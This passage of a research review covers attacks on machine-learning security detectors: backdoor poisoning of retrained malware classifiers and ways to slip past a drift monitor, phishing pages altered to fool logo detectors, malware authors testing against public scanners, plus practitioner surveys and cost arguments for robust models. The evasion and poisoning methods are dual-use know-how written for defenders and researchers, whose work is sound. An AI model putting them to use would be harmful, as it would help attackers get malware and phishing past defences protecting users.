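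A classifier and a monitor that measure different things can therefore make an attack harder, since changes that help the attacker evade one may make the other harder to evade. But this protection is weaker if the attacker knows that the defender uses CADE and aims for the centre of the harmless programs. Yang and colleagues found that attacks designed this way lost less of their success as the changes grew.

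### Poisoning the data used for updates

When defenders retrain on unfamiliar programs, an attacker can also try to influence the classifier by submitting unusual files. Yang and colleagues tested this with a backdoor, a pattern that causes a mistake only when it is present. The attacker adds the pattern to harmless programs and submits them. The analyst correctly labels them harmless, and the retrained classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker then adds the same pattern to malware.

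Correct labels don't prevent this attack. In the Windows test, 100 poisoned programs were enough for the pattern to get all the malware past the classifier when the attacker's substitute model was a similar neural network.

Adding more poisoned programs could reduce the attack's success against the classifier and monitor together. The autoencoder has to represent the poisoned programs differently to reconstruct them, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless class, so it moves programs with the pattern further away, where CADE flags them as unfamiliar. With a small autoencoder and a matching substitute, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 raised the average distance of malware with the pattern from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. A defender who enlarged the autoencoder to improve the monitor might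 lose this protection without noticing.

The experiment gave the attacker a large advantage because every program added during retraining was poisoned, whereas a real update would also include ordinary new software and malware. Like Acharya and Zhang, Yang and colleagues altered features without building programs, but their limits on which features could change were closer to those a real attacker faces.

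### Drift and evasion in the same test

Pierazzi and colleagues left open how drift and deliberate evasion are related. Pendlebury and colleagues had suggested that evasion is a deliberately caused worst case of drift. The two are similar in that both involve programs that a detector's training data don't represent well. But ordinary drift isn't aimed at a particular detector, whereas an attacker looks for the changes that a given detector handles worst. These changes may be small or may make malware resemble familiar harmless software, so a monitor that looks for large changes or unfamiliar programs can miss them.

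Existing measurements of drift also include some effects of evasion. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware authors submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise them until nothing detects them. Some of the decline in the TESSERACT experiments may therefore have occurred because malware authors were trying to evade commercial antivirus products and incidentally made their malware harder for DREBIN to recognise. Keeping the data in date order isn't enough to separate the effects of evasion from other causes of change.

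An experiment could at least measure whether drift makes a new attack easier. It would need four detection rates, as in this invented example:

| Malware | Unaltered | Altered to evade this detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| From the month after training | 90% | 30% |
| From a year later | 60% | ? |

In the first month, the attack reduces detection to a third of its former level. If it does the same a year later, the missing figure, which is the detection rate for altered malware at that point, will be 20%. A figure of 5% would mean that drift had made the attack more effective, and 40% would mean that the attack had lost much of its effect. Researchers who tested only altered malware from a year later could not interpret the result, because they would have no other figures to compare it with.

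To fill in this table with working programs, researchers would need the programs themselves, because feature vectors can't be run, and reliable dates for when each program first appeared. The attacker could copy code only from harmless programs that existed at the time. Each original and altered program would have to pass a behaviour test like the one Scano and colleagues used, preferably soon after the malware appeared, because old malware may depend on servers that have shut down. The defender would retrain using only the labels available at each date.

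Experimenters would also have to decide whether altered programs that the defender catches enter the training data. If they do, the attack changes the next version of the detector, and the attacker has to adapt to it. Running the experiment twice over the same period, with and without these programs in the training data, would show how much the defender learns from the attack.

None of the date-ordered experiments above does all of this. Scano and colleagues attacked apps from two periods and checked that the altered apps still worked, but the two datasets used different rules for labelling malware, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a detector's age. REPLICANT found that updating a hardened detector for drift alone can weaken it, so a defender should repeat the attack tests after every update, even one that restores accuracy on unaltered malware.

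## What has been observed in attacks on deployed systems

In laboratory attacks, researchers choose the method. Records from deployed systems show which methods real attackers use, but few such records are public. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

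These low numbers are hard to interpret because the database contains only failures that somebody noticed and chose to report. The victim of a successful evasion may never notice it, and a company that does may prefer not to disclose it.

Apruzzese and colleagues, including researchers from Meta and the antivirus company Norton, also studied three cases with help from people in industry: Facebook's defences against spam, a security company's phishing detector, and a contest in which people tried to get phishing pages past several detectors.

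### A detector inside a larger system

At Facebook, someone who wants to post a pornographic image with a link to a scam has to get past four layers, the last of which is the classifier that examines the post's content. Many papers on evading spam filters instead assume a single classifier that blocks or allows a post and whose decision the spammer can see.

| Layer | What it checks | What it might stop |
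|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is performing the action | A script that submits hundreds of test images |
| Access | Whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately | A fake account or a stolen one |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's | An account that posts far too quickly |
| Application | Whether the content breaks a rule | Nudity or hate speech |

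The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are in the application layer. The first three layers consist largely of familiar security measures, some of which need no machine learning. These measures also hinder the attacks in research papers. An attack that needs 2,000 queries in a short time looks like automation, so Facebook may stop it before the content classifier has returned many results.

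Attackers also have trouble learning from the system's responses. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it. If the spammer alters some pixels and the next attempt stays up, the new pixels may have fooled the classifier, or the account may have waited longer between posts. The layers also exchange information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious to the fake-account detector may get a lower limit on how often it can post. Another component then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, demand a CAPTCHA or wait, and its response to the same post can vary from one occasion to the next.

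The account describes the obstacles a spammer faces but doesn't show how well they work, because it gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops or how much gets through all four. Facebook has good reason not to publish those figures, since spammers could use them.

If a system blocks a post whenever any layer flags it, the share of attacks that succeed can't be higher than the share that gets past the content classifier. But systems often combine their components in other ways, which can create new weaknesses. When Evtimov and colleagues attacked their own organisation's systems with full access, many of the flaws they found were in the code that combined several models' outputs. For example, one model might fail to reject an invalid input and pass it to another that had not been trained on anything like it. Making each model more accurate did not fix such errors.

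Even with full knowledge of every component, the researchers seldom got an attack to work the first time. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, so that attackers can't keep correcting their mistakes. In systems that watch video, objects designed to fool the model often worked in one frame and failed in the next, and this inconsistency could itself reveal an attack.

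### What phishers changed on their pages

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another company to collect passwords. Some detectors compare a screenshot of the page with real sites and can flag it if, for example, it resembles PayPal's login page but its address doesn't belong to PayPal. The security company in the second case used a commercial system of this kind, with separate image classifiers for recognising logos, comparing pages and finding login forms. The system gave each page a score and sent uncertain cases to human analysts.

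Apruzzese and colleagues examined its records for July 2022 for the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. Out of hundreds of thousands of pages, the system had been unsure about 9,174. Two of the researchers checked these by eye until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion, which took 4,600 pages. The table shows what the phishers had done.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---:|
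| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped part of the page | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised words such as "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some phishers combined several tactics. Most of the tactics interfere with software that recognises logos or reads text in images. None requires knowledge of the model's gradients. Phishers had used some of them for decades, much like the spammers who covered their images with noise.

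The detector was uncertain about the other 4,500 pages for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo or a site's changing background pictures. These pages outnumbered those with apparent evasion by about 45 to 1, so a defender who treated every uncertain page as an attack would nearly always be wrong.

These 100 pages can't show how often the tactics succeed, because the sample leaves out both the most successful attempts and the least successful ones. If a blurred logo had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page would not have been among the 9,174, and neither were pages that the detector confidently blocked. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) refers to the company's "over 9k false negatives in one month", but the original study describes pages that the system sent to analysts, most of which showed no sign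 of evasion.

Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the phishers had used gradients, because a blurred logo looks the same whether someone chose it by guesswork or calculated it with a substitute model. They consider guesswork much more likely because it takes less effort and often works.

That reasoning depends on costs, which can change. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in an online exchange they quote that the main expense in such an attack is the engineering needed to build a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not the calculation. But someone only has to build the tool once, and if they sold it, other phishers could use gradient attacks without understanding them. AI coding tools may also make it cheaper to build. The pages from July 2022 are good evidence of what phishers found worthwhile then, but weaker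 evidence of what they will find worthwhile later.

### The same tactics in a larger collection

One company's records for one month might be unusual. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors from the research literature on a much larger collection of phishing pages. They started with 15.7 million phishing addresses that companies and internet providers had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group between July 2021 and July 2023. Their crawler opened 6.1 million of these. After removing error pages and limiting each group of similar pages to 1,000, they had 451,514 pages that imitated 270 brands.

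Ji and colleagues gave the detectors the same information about brands so that none would have an unfair advantage. The detectors still did worse than on the tidier data their designers had used, with a reported drop in performance of 20.7%. PhishZoo, an older system, flagged 78.25% of the phishing pages but also 93.2% of the legitimate ones, and it named the right brand only 12.78% of the time.

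Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some phishers had exploited the order in which a detector works. For example, if a detector looks for a login form first, a page without one may escape further checks. Others had used logos and layouts that the model could not tell apart from legitimate ones. Many had made simpler changes, such as recolouring or removing a logo. One page replaced the lower-case "facebook" logo with "FACEBOOK" in a different typeface. A person would still recognise the name, but a detector that compares logo images may not.

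Removing the logo works because several of these detectors find a logo on the page, match it to a list of known brands, and then check whether the page's address belongs to the matching brand. Without a logo, they have no brand to check the address against.

Phishers didn't cause all the failures. The models had learned only 110 of the 270 brands, and companies change their logos and login pages. A detector with an old logo in its list can miss a phishing page that copies the new one exactly. As with the company's records, counting every missed page as deliberate evasion would exaggerate how common it was.

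To separate the effects, Ji and colleagues altered logos from 110 popular websites. They made some visible changes like those phishers had used, and calculated others with white-box access to a model. Both kinds seriously weakened the detectors that rely on logos, and changes calculated for one detector often worked on others. Detectors that compare whole screenshots still flagged the pages but often named the wrong brand. The apparent rarity of calculated changes on real phishing pages therefore does not mean that logo-based detectors resist them.

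Ji and colleagues recommend that detectors also read the text on a page. This should help with the "FACEBOOK" example, but the phishers in the other study blurred and cropped company names, which makes them hard for software to read. They also recommend cleaning and rescaling images first, which mainly helps against small calculated changes.

The larger collection contains only pages that somebody recognised as phishing and reported, and the crawler couldn't open 61.1% of those, mostly because the server had shut down or the network connection failed. Pages that fooled everyone or disappeared within hours are likely to be missing. The detectors also ran without the address lists and analysts that a company would combine with them.

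### Whether people fall for the same pages

A phishing page has to get past the detector and then persuade a person to enter a password. Removing a logo may help the page avoid detection but make it less convincing. The phisher's success rate is roughly the share of people who see the page multiplied by the share of those who believe it.

Suppose a phisher sends a link to 10,000 people who would all click on it. A detector blocks an ordinary fake page for 95% of them, so 500 see it, and if 20% of those believe it, the phisher collects 100 passwords. A version with a blurred logo looks worse and convinces only 10%. But if the detector blocks it for just 40%, 6,000 people see it and the phisher collects 600 passwords. An evasive page can therefore collect more passwords than an ordinary one even if it is half as convincing.

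Yuan and colleagues ran two experiments, with 235 participants each, to measure how convincing evasive pages are. Each participant looked at 15 screenshots of pages from well-known brands and judged which were legitimate. In both experiments, 7 of the pages were legitimate. In the first, the other 8 were ordinary phishing pages. In the second, 4 were phishing pages the researchers altered to evade their own detector, and 4 were real evasive pages from the security company's records.

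The researchers' alterations were extra images at the bottom of the page, spelling mistakes, a visible password and a new background. People were about as likely to believe the altered pages as ordinary phishing pages, except that they recognised pages with spelling mistakes as phishing more often. They tended to overlook a changed background, although it altered far more of the screen than a few wrong letters did and a measure of distance between two images would rate it as the larger change.

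People also recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more often than ordinary phishing pages. This suggests that phishers sacrifice some persuasiveness to get past detectors, but the difference may partly reflect the brands imitated or the quality of the original fakes. The evasive pages came from 2022 and imitated only 8 of the 15 brands, while the ordinary ones came from a collection published in 2018 and covered all 15.

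Yuan and colleagues told participants in advance that the study was about phishing, so they expected people to do worse in everyday life. One result suggests that experience with a website offers little protection. Participants who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at recognising phishing pages that imitated it, perhaps because they were overconfident.

### Queries and working time in an evasion contest

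None of these records shows how much work the phishers put in. The third case, a contest that companies in the field organised in 2021, is less realistic but has better records of effort. Contestants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to alter it so that each page looked the same but evaded seven detectors. They could submit any page and see a probability of phishing from 0 to 1, and a result below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The organisers ranked contestants by most evasions, then by fewest queries.

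Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Judged by queries alone, the winners' attack took the least effort, at 32 queries per page, and the fourth team's took about 31 times as much.

The submission dates give a different impression of the effort involved. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, finished on day 42, the last day. The winners could therefore have spent up to 84 person-days, and the third-placed contestant at most 12, though nobody recorded the hours they actually worked. The fourth team's queries came mostly from a program and probably took little human effort.

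The rules encouraged the winners to use few queries. They had planned to copy the detectors by sending many queries, but when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred, they relied instead on their detailed knowledge of how web pages work. A phisher who could send queries freely would have little reason to spend weeks avoiding a few hundred queries, and would probably prefer the fourth team's method. If each query risked revealing the attack, the winners' method might be better.

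The Dagstuhl group had favoured the number of queries as a general measure. The contest shows how misleading this number can be on its own, and suggests that experimenters should at least record how many days and people an attack took.

The contest also gave attackers far more information than Facebook gives a spammer. Contestants saw a probability from each detector, so they could tell whether a change had helped even if the page was still caught. They could also change a page's code without changing its appearance, so they didn't have to make the page less convincing. The phishers in the security company's records faced detectors that examined the page's appearance, so many of their changes were visible to victims too. Whether a phisher loses victims by evading a detector therefore depends partly on what the detector examines.

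### Testing malware before release

Malware authors can get feedback more easily, because public services will examine any file that someone uploads. If they use these services to revise their programs, deployed detectors already face attackers with query access. Saul and colleagues cite *Needles in a Haystack*, by Graziano, Canali and colleagues, for the claim that malware authors revise their programs until nothing detects them, but the study supports a weaker version of that claim.

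Graziano and colleagues examined more than 32 million submissions made between 2006 and 2013 to Anubis, a public sandbox that, unlike VirusTotal, did not collect verdicts from many antivirus engines. They kept programs that individual users had uploaded before VirusTotal or the antivirus company Symantec had seen them, and looked for groups of very similar files uploaded within a short time. Their classifier, trained on 157 groups that an expert had labelled, flagged 3,038 groups as probable cases of malware development.

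In one case, someone uploaded three versions of a program in about a quarter of an hour, each less than a minute after creating it. The first ran normally. The second added a check that timed a certain operation, because the Anubis sandbox performed it more slowly than an ordinary computer. When the program detected the delay, it stopped after five seconds. The third only adjusted the limit. VirusTotal had no record of the first version, which suggests nobody ever used it in an attack. The new check hid the program from the sandbox, but VirusTotal's antivirus engines eventually identified the last version as a common trojan, a program that hides its malicious purpose.

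Many of the other groups consisted of small programs that only collected information about the sandbox. These cases are good evidence that authors test their programs on public services, but they don't show authors revising a program until no antivirus engine detects it.

In *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues followed VirusTotal for 102 days from October 2015, during which it received 153 million submissions. Of the 85,899 accounts or addresses that submitted Android files, they identified 1,623 as belonging to people developing malware. The signs included files uploaded less than a day after they were created and series of apps with the same digital signature. The researchers checked 406 cases by hand and found two mistakes.

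The 1,623 submitters uploaded 13,855 files, and no engine detected 8,833 of them (64%) when they first arrived. Huang and colleagues examined 890 of the undetected files and concluded that all were malicious, although they judged 752 of them by their similarity to other malware.

Detections fell between an author's earlier and later versions in only 99 series of uploads. They fell to zero in 45 of these, and 26 of those authors needed only about 20 to 30 minutes. Many series had only one to three new versions, though one had 59. The experiment by Scano and colleagues on VirusTotal's engines was close to what these authors did.

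The popular account, in which an author keeps revising a program until no engine detects it, therefore fits 45 observed series, a small part of the total. Most of the files had no detections to begin with. Some of their authors may have tested earlier versions elsewhere, and others may have written programs too new for any engine to recognise. A first test with no detections is still useful to an author, who learns that the program is ready for release without revision.

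The advantage also lasted. Huang and colleagues rescanned 198 of the confirmed but undetected files over about three weeks, and the engines began detecting only two. Weekly retraining will help a defender little if nobody labels these files as malicious in the meantime.

Not everyone counted was a criminal. One submitter in Singapore, who used 13 accounts to upload batches of evolving malware, was a security researcher testing antivirus engines for a conference paper. Such cases inflate the count, but malware authors who use a new account for each version reduce it, because their uploads don't appear as a single series. Yuan, Hu and colleagues, in *Towards Large-Scale Hunting for Android Negative-Day Malware*, searched for such authors by comparing features that are hard to disguise, such as the number of screens in an app and the permissions it requests. Among the 1.3 million new Android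 files that VirusTotal received in January 2016, they found 10 cases of malware under development, with 48 files that no engine had flagged. They found 15 more in data from May 2018 and confirmed that 80% of those were malware or otherwise unwanted software.

One example from their paper is LeakerLocker, which spread widely in July 2017. Somebody had uploaded a version to VirusTotal the previous November, and one engine flagged it at the time. Defenders had about eight months to act on that upload but didn't recognise its importance.

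Security companies can study what people upload to public services, so some malware authors have used private ones, which run the same antivirus engines without sharing the files. Huang and colleagues mention that police arrested two suspects in England for building such a service. Tests on private services do not appear in VirusTotal's data, so nobody can tell from these studies what share of all malware was tested by its authors before release.

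Even files in public databases can go unnoticed for years. Graziano and colleagues looked up 12 well-known targeted attack campaigns and found that Anubis had received at least one file from each before anyone announced the campaign's discovery. They don't claim that the attackers uploaded these files, which were already in use against victims. Several came from large American universities, perhaps through automatic monitoring. The delay between upload and public discovery ranged from one month for Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment, to 44 months for the spying program Regin.

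## Surveys of practitioners and audits of published research

Researchers have also asked people who build machine learning systems what attacks they have noticed and how much access outsiders have to the systems. Others have reviewed published papers to see which attackers the papers assume.

### How much access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues listed the access needed for each of the six attacks that researchers study most. They then asked 271 people who work with AI whether outsiders had that access to their systems. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities, including one for machine learning security. Participants were unpaid, and 201 of them answered every question.

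The six attacks include model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by collecting its outputs for many inputs, and attribute inference, in which an attacker uses a model's weights to deduce sensitive information about its training data. The table lists evasion twice because white-box and black-box attackers need different access.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Participants whose systems allowed it |
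|---|---|---:|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs, usually with outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | The model's weights | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible in at least one case in the sample, but attacks that require access to the training data or the model were possible in few cases. Another 7.4% of participants let outsiders submit inputs without seeing the outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on inputs that worked on a substitute model.

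These percentages probably understate the access that some attackers have. The questionnaire separated access for anyone from access within a company, and it counted clients as part of the company. But attackers can become clients, for example when a malware author buys an antivirus licence or a fraudster opens a bank account.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. They compared the number of queries participants allowed with the number that 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed.

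| Queries | Participants who allowed this many | Attacks that needed this many |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Most of the attacks fall in a range that few companies chose as their limit, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000. Across the last three rows, 24.1% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, more than half of those who allowed any. The mismatch is therefore smaller than a row-by-row comparison suggests. The categories also don't specify a time period, so a limit of 90 queries a day would allow 630 in a week.

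Attacks that need fewer queries would still be feasible against more systems. DroidBreaker, which usually evaded Android detectors within ten queries, would stay within almost any query limit in the table.

The evidence that threat models assume too much attacker power is stronger for poisoning. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed a larger share. In the survey, 30.3% of participants took no training data from public sources and 20.4% took less than a tenth. Even where most of the data are public, an attacker who can edit a few web pages controls only a small part of the data. But 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, so an attacker might be able to plant a backdoor in one of those models without touching the company's data.

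The survey covers AI projects of all kinds, and only about half of the participants had models in production. About 37 participants worked in cybersecurity and 13 in finance or insurance, but the published access figures don't separate them from the rest. The overall percentages are a poor guide to the systems that spammers and malware authors attack, because a mail filter has to accept messages from anyone, while a hospital can keep strangers from submitting scans to its model.

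Two other results are more relevant to those systems. About 53% of participants used between 10 and 1,000 features, far fewer than the pixels in most photographs, and 37.8% relied on an expert in the field. Grosse and colleagues suggest that attackers may need similar expertise to work out which feature changes are possible.

### Incidents and concern

An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 people whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions show that many did not mean an attack on a model.

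| What they described | People |
|---|---:|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Five people, or 3.6% of the sample, reported an attack on machine learning, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases involved autonomous vehicles that had misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job applicants used spam to improve their chances with a recruitment system. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, workers labeling training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they felt threatened by automation.

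The share is 1.4% if only the job applicants and the labellers count, and 10.1% if all nine unclear replies were also attacks on models. It depends so heavily on classification because people use the terms differently. When asked about membership inference, one participant described users who tried different comments to learn what a spam filter would block and shared the results with others. This is evasion with black-box access, but it matches none of the three evasion cases in the table.

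Another participant described something like poisoning without an attacker. One malware family had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The participant blamed a badly configured filter.

Undetected attacks make the true rate even harder to estimate. Suppose a share $t$ of companies have suffered an attack on a model, a share $d$ of those notice it, and a share $f$ of the others mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. The share that reports an attack is

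$$r = t\,d + (1-t)\,f$$

If $f$ is 2% and $r$ is 3.6%, then $t$ is about 1.8% when companies notice 90% of attacks, but 8.9% when they notice only 20%. Nobody knows $d$, the share of attacks that companies notice. The survey of 271 people included a question about how likely they were to notice an attack, but Grosse and colleagues could not use the answers, which were spread around the middle of the scale.

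Self-selection could bias the figures in either direction. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly from a community for users of a toolkit for testing models against attacks, and nine people declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. Both facts suggest that the participants were more interested in attacks than usual. But up to 35 of them may have been academics without industry experience. If none of those 35 had seen a circumvention, the rate among the rest would be 23% instead of 17.3%.

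About half of the participants (49.6%) thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely or very likely. When participants described their most pressing security challenges, before the survey had named any attack, they mentioned attacks on machine learning 21 times and ordinary security problems, such as controlling who can log in, 35 times.

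Grosse and colleagues also tested whether participants would worry about anything that sounded technical by describing an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Some participants rated it highly relevant, but as a group they rated it well below the real attacks. The ratings therefore carry some information, although five people dismissed evasion for reasons that concerned training data, apparently confusing evasion with poisoning.

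Bieringer and colleagues found similar confusion when they interviewed 15 practitioners for a study published in 2022. According to Grosse and colleagues, the interviews produced evidence of simple attacks on deployed systems. But the practitioners often didn't distinguish attacks on models from other security problems. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the study concluded most of them didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a system in production.

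Two studies from 2026 do little to update these figures. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The larger survey from 2022 had also found that people who knew about such attacks worried more. However, Kakkad and colleagues ran six tests, and only one result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. A sample this small can't show whether concern has risen since 2022.

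*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes a survey of security staff and consultants that included a question about adversarial AI. The survey went to institutions where the researchers had already conducted interviews, so it added people but no new organisations.

### What published papers assume

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) audits 30 papers that apply machine learning to security problems such as malware and intrusion detection, published at the four leading security conferences over about ten years. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, and a third helped settle disagreements. In doubtful cases, they chose the more lenient rating.

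| Stage | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Unrepresentative samples; inaccurate labels |
| Building the model | Training on information that would not be available in practice (data snooping); learning from irrelevant patterns; tuning on the test data |
| Measuring performance | Poor comparisons with other methods; unsuitable measures; ignoring how rare attacks are |
| Planning for use | Testing only in a laboratory; an inappropriate threat model |

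Every paper that Arp and colleagues reviewed had at least three of these mistakes. Unrepresentative samples affected 90% of the papers at least partly, data snooping 73%, and inappropriate threat models more than half. The percentages are only a rough guide to the wider literature, since the reviewers chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random.

The 73% includes papers that trained a detector on programs newer than those in the test, the error that TESSERACT measured. It also includes papers that used the test data while designing the model, or removed difficult samples using information that a real defender would lack. Arp and colleagues don't report these separately, so the audit doesn't show how common errors involving time are.

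Avoiding one kind of snooping doesn't prevent the others. TESSERACT was among the 30 papers, and several of its researchers also worked on the audit. It kept its data in date order but left out apps that only a few antivirus engines had flagged, which a real detector also has to classify. The audit's definitions count this omission as snooping.

To show how much such mistakes can matter, Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, a mixture that researchers can easily produce by accident. It detected 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play. In the mixed data, the web address of Google Play was one of the strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% between the two tests, because harmless apps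 outnumbered malware ten to one.

Arp and colleagues call a threat model inappropriate if it ignores attacks on the learning system, such as poisoning and evasion. The complaint that research gives attackers too much access is almost the opposite. Both can be right because they concern different papers. Researchers who build detectors often overlook the attacker, while those who attack models often assume an attacker with more data or queries than most companies would allow.

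Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the same four conferences from 2019 to 2021. About 63% used images, while only 5%, or around four papers, used data on malware, phishing or intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems.

The audit found that 73% of the papers mentioned economics, but it counted any mention, so the figure doesn't show how many papers estimated what an attack would cost.

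The audit found more papers with restricted attackers. In one, the attacker altered live network traffic without knowing which packets would come next. In another, the attacker targeted the software that prepared images for a model. The model correctly labelled the image it received, but that image no longer showed what the original had shown, so the system as a whole was wrong. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack.

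### Whether most companies need robust models

If few companies have noticed attacks on their models, making those models robust may not be the best use of their money. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most applications have no immediate need for robust models. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

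They express the choice as a comparison of expected costs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The ordinary model fails on every attack, while the robust one fails on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the robust model is cheaper if

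$$(1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p)+c_a p\big] < c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p$$

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z < pA$. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies would do better to keep the ordinary model.

They acknowledge that an attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. An honest borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. The table applies their inequality to other cases, again with 95% accuracy.

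| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 10 | 8.7 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.94 points |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.6 points |

The result depends on numbers that few companies know. Raff and colleagues used their own judgment to estimate the likelihood of each type of attack. They rated poisoning as unrealistic for an average company, although practitioners in the 2022 survey feared it most.

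The loss of accuracy from hardening also varies. The hardened version of DREBIN missed far more ordinary malware than the original, while the detector that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened lost no accuracy. In a case like theirs, the only drawback of making a detector robust is the resources needed for training.

Raff and colleagues would first try to make attacks harder by changing the system around the model. A company can require customers to register with a credit card, add rules that don't depend on machine learning, or retrain so often that an attack soon stops working. It can also attach a digital signature to each training example and its label, so that any later change is obvious.

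One example from Raff and colleagues is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals animated stolen photographs to pass the check and obtained \$77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key, which would have protected the office without a better face-recognition model.

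Some of these measures are weak against attacks on security software. Even frequent retraining does little against an attack as short as DroidBreaker's, and signatures don't stop a backdoor hidden in correctly labelled files.

Raff and colleagues also make exceptions that cover much of computer security. They recommend robust models for governments, for banks, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They accept that robust training was one of the few options for the antivirus product Cylance, after researchers studied a copy and found text that made it classify malware as harmless. Antivirus companies sell their software to the public, so they can't keep attackers from examining it. The claim that most applications don't need robust models may therefore be true while many malware and fraud detectors do need them.

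Everyone else disagrees mainly about timing. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past its defences. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. The surveys contain no evidence that attacks on models became so common, which supports some patience.

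Companies have reason to prepare early because attackers choose the easiest method, and that method changes as companies improve their other defences. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models eventually to become the easiest option against a company that has strengthened everything else, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Arp and colleagues go further and want researchers to test every new security system against an attacker who knows how it works. Such a test takes much less work than robust training and would show a company how exposed it is before it has to decide whether to use that training.

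A company that waits also needs a way to notice when attacks begin. Raff and colleagues suggest having experts recheck a random sample of the model's decisions. If they recheck 1,000 and find no attacks, the share of attacks is probably below 0.3%. That could be enough for a company if an attack costs it no more than an ordinary error, because a share that low would justify giving up less than 0.3 points of accuracy. But if an attack costs 100 times as much, as it might for a bank, a share of 0.3% would justify giving up 22 points. The bank would need a much larger sample, and experts who can recognise a fraudulent payment that looks like an honest one.

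## Threat models for new social and economic uses

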